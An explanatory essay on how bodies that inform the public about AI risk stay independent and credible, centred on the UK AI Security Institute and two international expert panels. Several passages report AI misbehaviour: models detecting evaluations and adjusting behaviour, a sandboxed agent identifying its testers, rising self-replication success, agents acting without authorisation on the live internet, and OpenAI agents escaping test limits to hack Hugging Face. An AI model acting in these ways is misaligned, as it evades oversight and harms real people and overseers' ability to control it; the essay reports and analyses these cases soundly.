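# Independence and credibility of bodies that inform the public about AI risk

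## What a public-information body is, and what it can be independent of

A public-information body is an organisation whose task is to inform citizens about a risk, and which does not license, inspect or fine those who create it. Governments, charities and industries have set up such bodies for older hazards, including radiation and tobacco. Artificial intelligence (AI) presents a similar need. A handful of companies build the most capable systems and know more about their faults than outsiders do, and the law that might require them to share this knowledge is recent and patchy. A citizen who wants to know how dangerous a system is, or what went wrong with one, depends largely on the company that built it and on officials who may have a stake in the answer.

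A public-information body needs independence, because it adds little if it repeats what one of those parties tells it to say, and credibility, because it adds nothing if nobody believes it. The two don't always go together, since audiences sometimes trust an organisation that has no independence and distrust one that has a great deal.

A developer is a company that builds and releases AI systems. A regulator is a public authority that sets or enforces binding rules on developers. Specialists in risk distinguish risk assessment, the scientific judgement of how large a risk is, from risk management, the decision about what to do about it, which normally falls to a regulator or a minister. Public-information bodies belong on the assessment side. Some carry out assessments and some explain the work of others, but none decides whether a product stays on the market.

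### Regulators, auditors, campaigners and press offices

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adopts the scholar Mark Bovens's three conditions for holding a company to account. Outsiders must be able to observe the company's conduct (information), a competent authority must be able to make the company justify that conduct (debate), and the authority must be able to impose consequences if the justification fails (judgment). The paper rates the United States Food and Drug Administration as strong on accountability for AI medical devices because all three conditions are met there, including the power to withdraw a device's authorisation. A public-information body differs from a regulator in that it supplies information and may contribute to the debate but has no part in the judgment. Developers therefore have less reason to fear it, but it also has no enforcement record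 to defend.

An auditor checks one firm against a fixed standard, usually for a client, who often controls the report. Campaign groups have already decided what they think should happen and collect evidence for it, though that evidence may be excellent. A press office speaks for its institution and clears its statements with its leaders. Real organisations can combine these roles. A regulator's science department can do much of the work of a public-information body, and France, which long kept its nuclear experts in a separate institute, has merged that institute into the regulator.

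The International Association for Public Participation publishes a scale of how much say governments can give citizens in a decision, from informing them, through consulting and involving them, to letting them decide. Informing, the lowest level, means giving people "balanced and objective information" that helps them understand a problem and the options for dealing with it. Governments do not do this well for AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI policy. The three governments received 510, 73 and 326 submissions respectively. All of them supplied some background material, but Aaronson and Moreno judged that none made an effective effort to ensure citizens had the information they needed to comment. Three calls for comment are a small sample, and a standing body might do better than a ministry running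 a consultation to a deadline.

### When the regulator is a party to the dispute

In an invented case, a developer sells an AI assistant that reads and answers people's letters. In March its engineers find that the assistant occasionally sends one customer's documents to another, and the company reports the fault to the regulator, as the law requires. The regulator files the report and does nothing more. In September a newspaper discovers that one of its readers has a stranger's medical letters, then learns of the March report, and citizens ask what happened.

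The regulator is ordinarily a better source than any outsider, because it holds the file, employs people who understand it, and can compel the developer to hand over more. But every answer it could give in September bears on its own conduct. If the March report described the fault clearly, the regulator was negligent, and if the report was vague, the developer has something to explain. Any account the regulator gives will therefore divide blame between itself and somebody else, and its lawyers will probably advise it to say as little as possible. Even if it publishes a scrupulous chronology that happens to clear it, a sceptical reader can't tell that document from a self-serving one. The developer's account has the same problem in reverse, and the minister who answers for the regulator in parliament has his own reasons to want the story kept short.

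Ennser-Jedenastik (2015), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, notes that governments can hand a task to a specialised agency to win back public confidence after a scandal, when people suspect ministers of negligence or even complicity. The same reasoning applies when people suspect the agency itself.

Courts, ombudsmen and parliamentary inquiries do not fill this gap, because they are slow and exist to determine fault. They have powers that no public-information body has, and in a grave case they should settle who was at fault. But in September the assistant's users more urgently want to know whether their own letters have gone astray and whether to switch the assistant off.

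### Independent of whom

A body that set out to answer those users would face pressure from four groups. The regulator would want its inaction to look reasonable, the developer would want the fault to look small, and ministers would want the affair to end. If the body depends on donors with a cause, they may hope the affair proves what they have long believed about AI, whether that the technology is out of control or that the alarm about it is overblown.

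Removing one of these influences often introduces another, and funding is the clearest example. If the government funds the body from general taxation, developers have no financial hold on it, but a minister embarrassed by its findings will help set the next year's grant. Parliament could reduce the minister's influence by replacing the grant with a statutory levy, a payment the law requires from every firm in an industry. Developers would then have a lasting interest in the size of the levy and how the body spends it, although a firm that cannot withhold its payment has far less leverage than a donor who can. Money from a charitable foundation would free the body from both ministers and developers, but foundations that pay for work on AI risk tend to hold views about it, and a body that found a particular danger smaller than its funder supposed could not be sure its grant would be renewed.

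A public-information body that distances itself from the regulator risks losing access to information the regulator holds, such as the March report. The body might then be free to publish but lack the information to do so.

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, use a list of legal protections to measure agencies' independence from politicians only. An agency ranks as more independent on their scale if it is funded by fees from the firms it regulates than if it is funded by government grants. This is consistent with their aim, but it also means that an agency can rise on the scale by becoming financially dependent on the industry it oversees.

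It is less clear whether agencies generally trade independence from politicians for independence from industry. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, hold that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters", so one with little independence from politicians should have a good deal from the firms it regulates. Hanretty and Koop tested the related idea that, in countries where business and government work closely together, agencies might rely on industry and so resist politicians better. They found no such effect on their overall measure of independence. The trade-off is a risk for anyone designing a body, but the evidence does not show that it is inevitable.

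### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence means the protections written in a law, charter or contract, such as fixed terms and a guaranteed budget. Actual independence means that the body decides in practice what it says, without yielding to those it reports on or depends on. The idea of formal independence comes from research on central banks. Political scientists later applied it to regulatory agencies, where they distinguish it from actual independence. Both ideas need some adjustment for a body that doesn't regulate anyone.

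*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005), a study of 17 countries and seven sectors, gives two reasons why a government might limit its own control over a regulator. Promises about future policy are more credible if the politicians who made them cannot easily go back on them, and a government that expects to lose office may want to make its policies harder for its successors to change. The pattern across sectors fits the first reason. Regulators of energy, telecoms and finance, where there are private investors to reassure, have more formal independence than regulators of food safety and the environment. AI risk looks more like food safety in this respect, because the people who need reassuring are members of the public, who have no capital to withhold.

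The list of formal protections is fairly settled. Gilardi's index, as Gilardi and Maggetti describe it, covers the status of the head and the board (length of term, appointment, grounds for dismissal, renewal, and whether they may hold other public posts), the agency's relationship with elected politicians, its finances and internal organisation, and its legal powers to regulate. Hanretty and Koop leave out powers, which they treat as a separate feature of an agency. Their choice suits public-information bodies much better, because a body with no power to fine anyone would otherwise score as dependent for that reason alone.

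Actual independence is harder to observe. Gilardi and Maggetti look for signs such as how often people move between the agency and politics or industry, how often the agency meets with politicians or firms, and who influences its budget. They use these signs to assess independence from both politicians and regulated firms. A public-information body might also yield to the regulator, so its independence from the regulator needs to be assessed too.

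Gilardi and Maggetti compare the formal independence that law gives 16 European regulators with their independence from politicians in practice. The relationship is slightly positive but not statistically significant, and formal independence explains about 5 per cent of the variation in practice. The German finance regulator and the Swedish competition authority are more independent in practice than on paper, while the Swedish finance regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator are less so. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

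Hanretty and Koop work on a larger scale, with 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries and the careers of 321 chief executives. They could not observe the agencies' decisions directly, so they estimated actual independence from how often a new government was followed within six months by a new agency head, and from how quickly heads turned over in general. Formal independence alone had almost no correlation with actual independence (0.03). Once they allowed for the rule of law in each country and the number of political actors whose consent a government needs, formal independence had a statistically significant but modest effect. An agency one standard deviation higher in formal independence scored about 0.2 higher in actual independence, on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.82. The rule of law had by far the largest effect. They calculate that for the Greek financial markets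 regulator to be as independent in practice as the German one, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also grant the agency nearly the strongest legal protections in the sample. The effect of formal independence is also somewhat fragile, since it fell just below the usual thresholds of significance when they counted changes of head within nine or twelve months instead of six.

These figures also need caution when applied to a body that informs the public, because they measure whether the head keeps the job, not what the agency says. A director who kept the post for years by never publishing anything awkward would look independent. Hanretty and Koop discuss this objection and argue that the longest-serving heads in their data show no sign of subservience. That is reassuring about regulators in Western Europe but is little evidence about information bodies.

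Governments rarely dismiss agency heads outright. By far the most common political exit in Hanretty and Koop's examples is the government's decision not to reappoint someone whose term has run out. They cite the head of the British Office of Fair Trading, whom the Labour government declined to reappoint. Some observers told the *Financial Times* in 2000 that the real reason was his refusal of politically inspired demands for inquiries. Governments can also exert influence through the initial appointment. Ennser-Jedenastik studied about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 regulatory agencies in 16 countries between 1996 and 2013, and found that people with ties to a governing party were much more likely to be appointed to agencies with greater formal independence. He argues that politicians who lose control over an agency's decisions try to recover it by choosing who makes them. Party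 ties do not prove that an appointee obeys the party. But if a statute protects the head of a public-information body from dismissal and lets a minister alone choose that head, it may only shift political interference to the time of appointment.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

A body's credibility is how much an audience believes it. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, use the word more narrowly, for whether people perceive information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. They treat it as one of three qualities, along with salience and legitimacy. Information is salient if it is relevant to a choice somebody actually faces, when they face it. It is legitimate if people perceive the process behind it as fair and as taking account of the values and interests of the people affected. The group published a journal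 version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, in 2003.

All three qualities are judgements that an audience makes, so the same finding can be credible to engineers but not to patients. Most people cannot check technical claims for themselves. Cash and colleagues observe that they judge instead by how the work was done, who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. Information that falls too low on any one of the three qualities tends to go unused, however well it does on the others. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which scientists had written for them, because it dealt with questions they were not asking. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists.

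In the invented case, a flawless technical account of the assistant's fault would be credible but useless if it appeared two years later. An account that appeared within a week, after talks with only the developer, would be salient, but many of the affected customers would think it unfair. Raising one quality can lower another. Cash and colleagues point out that scientists who work closely with decision makers ask more relevant questions but look less impartial, while those who isolate themselves to protect their credibility lose touch with what people need to know. They base this on case studies of water management, farm research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, and they do not claim to know where the thresholds lie.

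Independence accounts for only part of a body's credibility. Gilardi and Maggetti describe a comparison of how national newspapers covered the British and Swiss competition commissions in 2006 and 2007. The British commission came out well on credibility, but the Swiss one did not, plausibly because it did not appear independent of industry, even though it was independent of politicians. Newspaper coverage does not directly measure public trust, unlike surveys that ask people whom they believe about a risk.

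### Four questions to put to any such body

Most of what protects or undermines a public-information body comes out under four questions.

A public-information body's independence depends less on who funds it than on whether the funder can cut off the money in response to a finding. A levy fixed in law for ten years may provide the same sum as a grant that a minister renews each spring, but the grant is easier to cut off.

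A body's independence depends partly on who appoints and removes the people in charge. Governments often remove a head by not renewing their term, so a single long, non-renewable term protects a head better than a shorter renewable one. A head who hopes to work for an AI developer afterwards also has a reason to soften criticism of developers.

A body has a publication right if it can publish a finding when it chooses, without anyone's permission. The right includes timing because a minister who delays a report until after an election, or a developer who delays it until after a product launch, can reduce its influence without changing the text.

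A public-information body may get its information through a legal right to documents, from what developers volunteer, from the regulator's files, or from its own tests. Rost notes that recent AI models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so even tests with complete access to a model do not guarantee a true picture of it.

Research on regulators covers funding and appointments in detail but includes very little on publication or sources. Among the formal protections that Hanretty and Koop list, the closest to a right to publish is an item on whether the agency's annual report needs government approval. This omission matters little for regulators, because they can compel evidence and their decisions take effect whether or not anyone reads them. But a public-information body's only output is what it publishes, so even one with perfect scores on funding and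 tenure could be a mouthpiece if someone else had to approve its reports.

### Who regulates AI at the end of 2026

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the large models that underlie chatbots and many other products. It can fine the companies that provide these models and demand documents from them.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and the states do most of the regulating. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. However, none of the federal attempts to override those laws has been a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over the technology industry's objections, while Colorado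 replaced its 2024 act with a lighter one based on notices. The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train very large models. Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive and developers have to report more safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors.

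The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI (the most capable models). A government update in September 2026 did not list a bill to create one, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

A preliminary search in late 2026 found no country with a dedicated public-information body for AI separate from its regulator, though it could have missed a small office or one that a ministry describes in other terms. Several organisations do part of the job. One of the newest is a cross-party group in the US House of Representatives, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues report had more than two dozen members at its launch in November. When an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises it, the caucus plans to find out why through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence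 community. It will report to Congress, and the people who write its reports will also vote on the bills that follow.

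## A government institute that reports on AI risk: the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research organisation that tests the most capable AI systems and reports on what they can do. It cannot fine a developer or keep a model off the market, and it has no statute of its own. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented the plan to Parliament in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In the foreword, the minister called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity".

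The institute only partly fits the definition of a public-information body, because it works primarily for the state. *Our Research Agenda* gives its purpose as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. On an older page about its work, the institute listed testing systems before release, informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and research, including more than £15 million in grants. The list did not include informing citizens. But the institute publishes for a general audience, and it provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by a panel of experts.

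### From safety to security

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), DSIT said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

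Kyle explained the change in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (2025), arguing that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. His argument resembles the distinction between risk assessment and risk management, and it is partly persuasive because people disagree about which differences in treatment are unfair. But whether an AI system treats two groups of job applicants differently is a question of fact, which scientists can test much as they test whether a system helps with a cyber-attack. Kyle's argument justifies keeping the institute from deciding which differences are unfair, but not from testing whether a system treats groups differently.

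The press release quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work would not change, but the institute described that work differently afterwards. The newsletter Transformer, in *The AI Security era has begun* (2025), quoted a Politico report that the institute had removed references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to individual welfare from its website. It had also replaced "public accountability" as a reason for evaluating models with keeping the public safe and secure. Transformer thought the government mainly wanted to please the new Trump administration, though this was commentary without inside evidence. It welcomed the narrower focus because it expected arguments about bias to get in the way of work on catastrophic risks. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said at the time that the institute still took seriously the risk of losing control of very advanced systems.

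Whatever the motive, a minister changed which harms the institute would study, and he did it without legislation. Control over scope can matter as much as control over findings, because a body that never tests for discrimination will have no awkward results about it to publish or suppress.

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT, the institute's parent department. In *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced that it would take over the institute, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. The same reorganisation created an AI taskforce to pursue the technology's benefits for growth and public services. The institute therefore studies the risks of AI in the same department as officials whose job is to spread its use. This conflict also existed under DSIT, which promoted the AI industry. Its press release about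 renaming the institute also announced an agreement with the developer Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

Hogarth publicly criticised the reorganisation. *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (2026), an article in the business magazine Raconteur, reported his warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. His criticism of a new prime minister's decision shows that he has some freedom to speak as chair, although a complaint about Whitehall structures is less sensitive than a finding about the safety of AI in a government service.

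### Who pays and who appoints

The institute is well funded. The Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million a year for the institute. In a press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), 10 Downing Street said the latest Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. It did not say how much of this money would go to the institute.

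The institute is publicly funded, and no law guarantees its budget for any number of years, so its funding depends on the current government's support for its work. Governments of both main parties have supported it so far, but none of its findings is known to have seriously embarrassed either of them.

Its leaders also depend on ministers. Jade Leung was already the institute's chief technology officer when she became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) set out that she would divide her time between the institute and Downing Street and report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office, Burnham and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she was becoming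 both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI taskforce.

When one of the institute's leaders also advises on the government's AI policy, the institute's findings can reach decision-makers quickly. In Cash and colleagues' terms, this makes the information more salient but puts its legitimacy at risk, because a citizen who doubts the policy has little reason to regard the institute as independent.

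The institute recruits from the AI industry and the intelligence services. Leung previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Adam Beaumont, an earlier interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Most people who understand the most capable models learned about them at the companies that build them, so a rule against hiring from developers would leave the institute short of expertise. Conflicts of interest are usually managed instead, for example by keeping staff away from tests of a former employer's models or restricting the shares they may hold. Civil servants are subject to general rules on impartiality, outside interests and the jobs they may take after leaving. A search in late 2026 found no published conflict-of-interest rules specific to the institute, and no conclusions by a parliamentary committee on its independence or legal footing.

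Parliament has taken more interest in people connected to the institute. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA after accepting a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford is a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, and ARIA is a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called his position "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve.

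Sunak, who launched the institute as Prime Minister, has also become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official advice on his appointment, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, records that he had limited dealings with the company while in office and that nothing suggested he had made decisions in the hope of a job. Neither case shows that a developer influenced the institute, but together they show that the group of people involved is small and that the same few companies often hire from it.

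### Access by consent

The institute sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Three months later the arrangement looked less secure. *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* (2026), from the radio station LBC, described a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, and Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to reduce them. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. In the remarks LBC quoted, neither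 Burnham nor the spokesperson said whether the report was true.

The public learned of this dispute from a newspaper. An institute with a secure right to publish could have announced the refusal itself, and the prospect of such an announcement might make a developer less likely to refuse. But an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has reason to keep quiet, because a company that dislikes the publicity may withhold its next model too.

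Legislation could change this. According to Transformer, Kyle told *The Times* in February 2025 that the government would make the voluntary testing agreements compulsory. In December 2025, the LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* complained that no bill had appeared, and there was still no such law in late 2026. The article proposed making the institute the regulator, to enforce a ban on AI systems more capable than humans. The institute would then presumably have the power to demand access to models, but it would also have an enforcement record to defend. Parliament could instead require developers to give the institute access and leave the penalties for refusal to a separate regulator.

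Having access to an AI system does not settle what a test of it shows. Rost ranks six arrangements for governing AI by how far the systems' capability exceeds that of their overseers, and puts the institute's gap second largest, behind only that of developers' voluntary commitments. In April 2026 the institute described placing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This was one agent in one experiment, but it fits Rost's warning that models can detect a test.

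The search also found no published account of what developers may ask the institute to leave out of its findings. The clearest evidence is what the institute has chosen to publish.

### What the public gets to read

The AI Security Institute's main publication for a general audience is the Frontier AI Trends Report, published on 18 December 2025. It draws on two years of tests and is written for policymakers, industry leaders and the public. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as an accessible summary intended to cut through "hype and misinformation". The report is limited to assessment and makes no policy recommendations. The government has said that it will become a regular publication.

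The institute found that AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber security tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, and that a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time. The length of some cyber tasks that systems could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute's testers found a way round the safety rules of every system they examined, although the time this took had grown from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

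Two accounts published at the time presented the institute's findings differently. DSIT's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), began its summary of the results with the improvement in safeguards and said "huge strides are being made". Transformer's headline was *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* (2025). Transformer also reported that success in tests of whether models could copy themselves across computers had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The institute added that models were unlikely to manage this in real conditions and that there was no evidence yet that they had tried to do so spontaneously. DSIT left self-replication out of its headline findings. Both accounts were accurate, but a citizen who read only the press release, which was written by the government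 and not the institute, would have come away calmer.

techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a note by the technology industry's trade association, explains that the institute tested more than 30 models and combined the results to show general trends. This is a reasonable way to show the pace of progress, and it avoids telling attackers which systems are weakest. It is much less useful to someone deciding which assistant to trust. The institute found that the strength of safeguards varied a great deal, usually according to how much effort the company had put into them, so differences between developers are among the things users would most want to know.

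The institute sometimes names companies in its findings, as in its published evaluation of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders cannot tell who decides when to name a company, or whether the company has a say.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

On Sunday 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed a four-page letter to Burnham about the prospect of AI systems building their own successors. Burnham quoted from it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office published it that afternoon. The government's website, GOV.UK, lists the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) as a publication by the Prime Minister's Office and Burnham. The directors also posted it on the institute's site as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). That page still described the institute as part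 of DSIT, which Burnham had abolished four months earlier.

Their main conclusion was that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They introduced it with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times. They were firmer about safety methods, seeing "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months.

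The business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) summarised the directors' evidence, which came from three years of the institute's research and from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. Anthropic's Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26 per cent of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

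The directors were concerned about partial automation too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and an error those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Outsiders may learn of such problems late, because developers increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some.

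The directors were frank about the letter's weaknesses. They did not know when development would accelerate, or by how much. They thought that shortages of computing power and new training data could slow it, as could current systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that many of their figures were the developers' own internal estimates. That admission matters most, because the developers gain when investors and customers believe their models are powerful. The institute cannot easily check the figures because so much of the work happens where outsiders can't see it, a problem the institute itself complains about.

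UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, mentions a possible reason to publish something so uncertain. The directors warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might become available only after the process had begun. If they are right, waiting for firm evidence would mean warning people too late.

Those who passed on the directors' message conveyed less of its uncertainty. Burnham read out their words in full, including "highly uncertain", but then warned of a "dangerous tipping point" himself. The Associated Press wrote that the institute believed its conclusion "though is not certain", a much weaker caveat. 10 Downing Street left the phrase out of its press release and wrote of "growing risks". The full text was public, so anyone could correct the impression, but few people read a four-page letter when a summary is available.

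Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter. In it, the directors candidly told the head of a government that wants to expand the use of AI that nobody can show existing safety methods will be adequate. But the letter also helped Burnham. He was about to call for an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20, and it gave him the scientific case on the day he needed it. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors signed it. The timing suggests that the directors may have written it with publication in mind.

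The letter was advice to a prime minister, who could have kept it private, since no statute gives the directors the right to publish over his objection. The episode is therefore better evidence of the directors' willingness to give a frank opinion than of their power to publish one. A harder test would be a letter concluding, for example, that the Cabinet Office's own plans for AI in the civil service were unsafe.

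The directors also promised draft voluntary standards for developers within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. Downing Street wants the institute to publish details before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Writing standards moves the institute from assessing risks towards managing them. If an accident happens even though developers complied with its standards, the institute will have a reason to defend the standards.

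### When the institute's own tests went wrong

On 4 August 2026 the institute disclosed a failure of its own in *Incident Report* (2026), which it published alongside a full technical report. Its security team had noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its research systems on 28 July, during a routine cyber security evaluation. The AI agents being tested had acted without authorisation on the live internet, against real people and organisations.

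For the evaluation, the institute ran a single security challenge 122 times with several models. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of those runs, about 8 per cent. The institute said it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, to find out what they could do in the wrong hands. Responsibility could therefore lie partly with the developers, whose models behaved this way, and partly with the institute, which chose the conditions. The institute was in a similar position to the regulator in the invented case of the misdirected letters.

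The institute handled this better than that regulator did. It published within a week of the discovery, under its own name, and gave the number of runs and the conditions it had chosen, both of which invite criticism. It said it had contained the incident within roughly an hour. That hour is counted from the discovery, so it measures how quickly staff responded, not how long the agents had been active before anyone noticed.

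The disclosure is better evidence of independence than the November letter, because it did not obviously benefit the government. But the institute was reporting on its own tests, so someone else would have to examine the records to check whether it was lenient with itself. A parliamentary committee could ask for that. On 4 September, a month after the disclosure, Onwurah put four questions to Narayan about a similar incident at OpenAI, whose agents had escaped their test limits in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. She asked nothing about the institute's own incident. Any question about it would have gone to a minister in the department that runs the institute.

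## Two international expert panels on AI

Two international groups of experts review the science of AI, mainly for governments, though anyone can download what they publish. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute help to produce it. The other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, belongs to the United Nations. Both groups summarise existing research and run no tests of their own, and neither can license or punish a developer. The UN panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, called governments "our primary audience" when she launched its first report, but added that the public was "never far from our minds", according to a United Nations transcript.

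A single minister can change the scope of a national institute or move it to another department. An international body is backed by many governments, so each has less control over it. Someone still has to pay the staff, choose the experts and settle the wording of the reports, and the two panels have arranged this very differently.

### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared scientific account of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. The UK government commissioned the first edition, which came out in January 2025. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired both.

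Under Bengio, two lead writers and several chapter leads direct a team of more than 30, most of whom work at universities, research institutes or think tanks. The team sends early drafts to outside specialists, then combines the drafts into one. An advisory panel nominated by governments, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society comment on the combined draft. The 18 companies that commented on the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers saw the assessment of their own technology before the public did. The writers take up comments "where appropriate" and are free to reject them. The acknowledgements list the companies but not what each asked for, so readers can't tell whether any wording was softened at a developer's request.

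Many advisory panel members work for the governments that nominated them. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members*, a list from an earlier stage of the project, includes France's national coordinator for AI and the head of Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure. Officials like these have policies to protect. The UK government described the first edition as "overseen" by the panel, which suggests some control. Bengio and colleagues describe a narrower role in the 2026 edition, where the panel "provided technical feedback only" and the writing team had "full discretion" over the content. They make no policy recommendations and keep to risk assessment.

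These protections rest on the writers' own description of how they work, and no statute or treaty backs the series. The Crown owns the copyright in the 2026 edition, a British minister wrote one of the forewords, and nine of the 14 named members of the secretariat work at the UK AI Security Institute. The other five work at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded. If the British government disliked the findings, it would have no right to change them, but it could withdraw its staff, and the writers would then have to find another host.

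The 2026 edition also covers less than its predecessor. The 2025 edition dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, while the new one concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. Bengio attributed the change to extensive consultation and a wish to complement the UN panel's broader work. The UK institute had stopped working on bias a year earlier, on a minister's decision. Bengio and colleagues do not connect the two changes, and a team with limited time has good reasons to cover fewer subjects well. Still, both the report and the institute that supplies most of its secretariat have moved away from discrimination, so citizens who want to know about it have to look elsewhere.

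### The United States and the 2026 edition

The US government very probably nominated no advisers for the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues list the countries and organisations that did, and the United States is not among them, though China, India, France, Germany and Japan are. The list begins with the word "including", so it might be incomplete, but its 32 entries (29 countries and three international organisations) are enough to account for the "over 30" they claim.

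The writers give no reason. The US government's stated reasons for opposing the UN panel only partly fit here. One, that the UN should not be involved in this field, can't apply to a report that Britain hosts. Another, a dislike of international bodies that authoritarian governments may influence, could apply because China has an adviser on the Safety Report, but this is a guess.

The absence of the United States probably did little harm to the science, since researchers at Harvard, Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Berkeley helped write the report and the largest American developers reviewed it. The political harm is greater, because the US government, which has the most power over those developers, has no nominee who took part in the work and could vouch for it in Washington.

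### How the United Nations chose its panel

The UN panel has a firmer legal basis, a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, created a panel of 40 members who serve for three years in their personal capacity, so none of them represents a government or an employer. They must produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add thematic briefs when they see fit. The resolution excludes military uses of AI.

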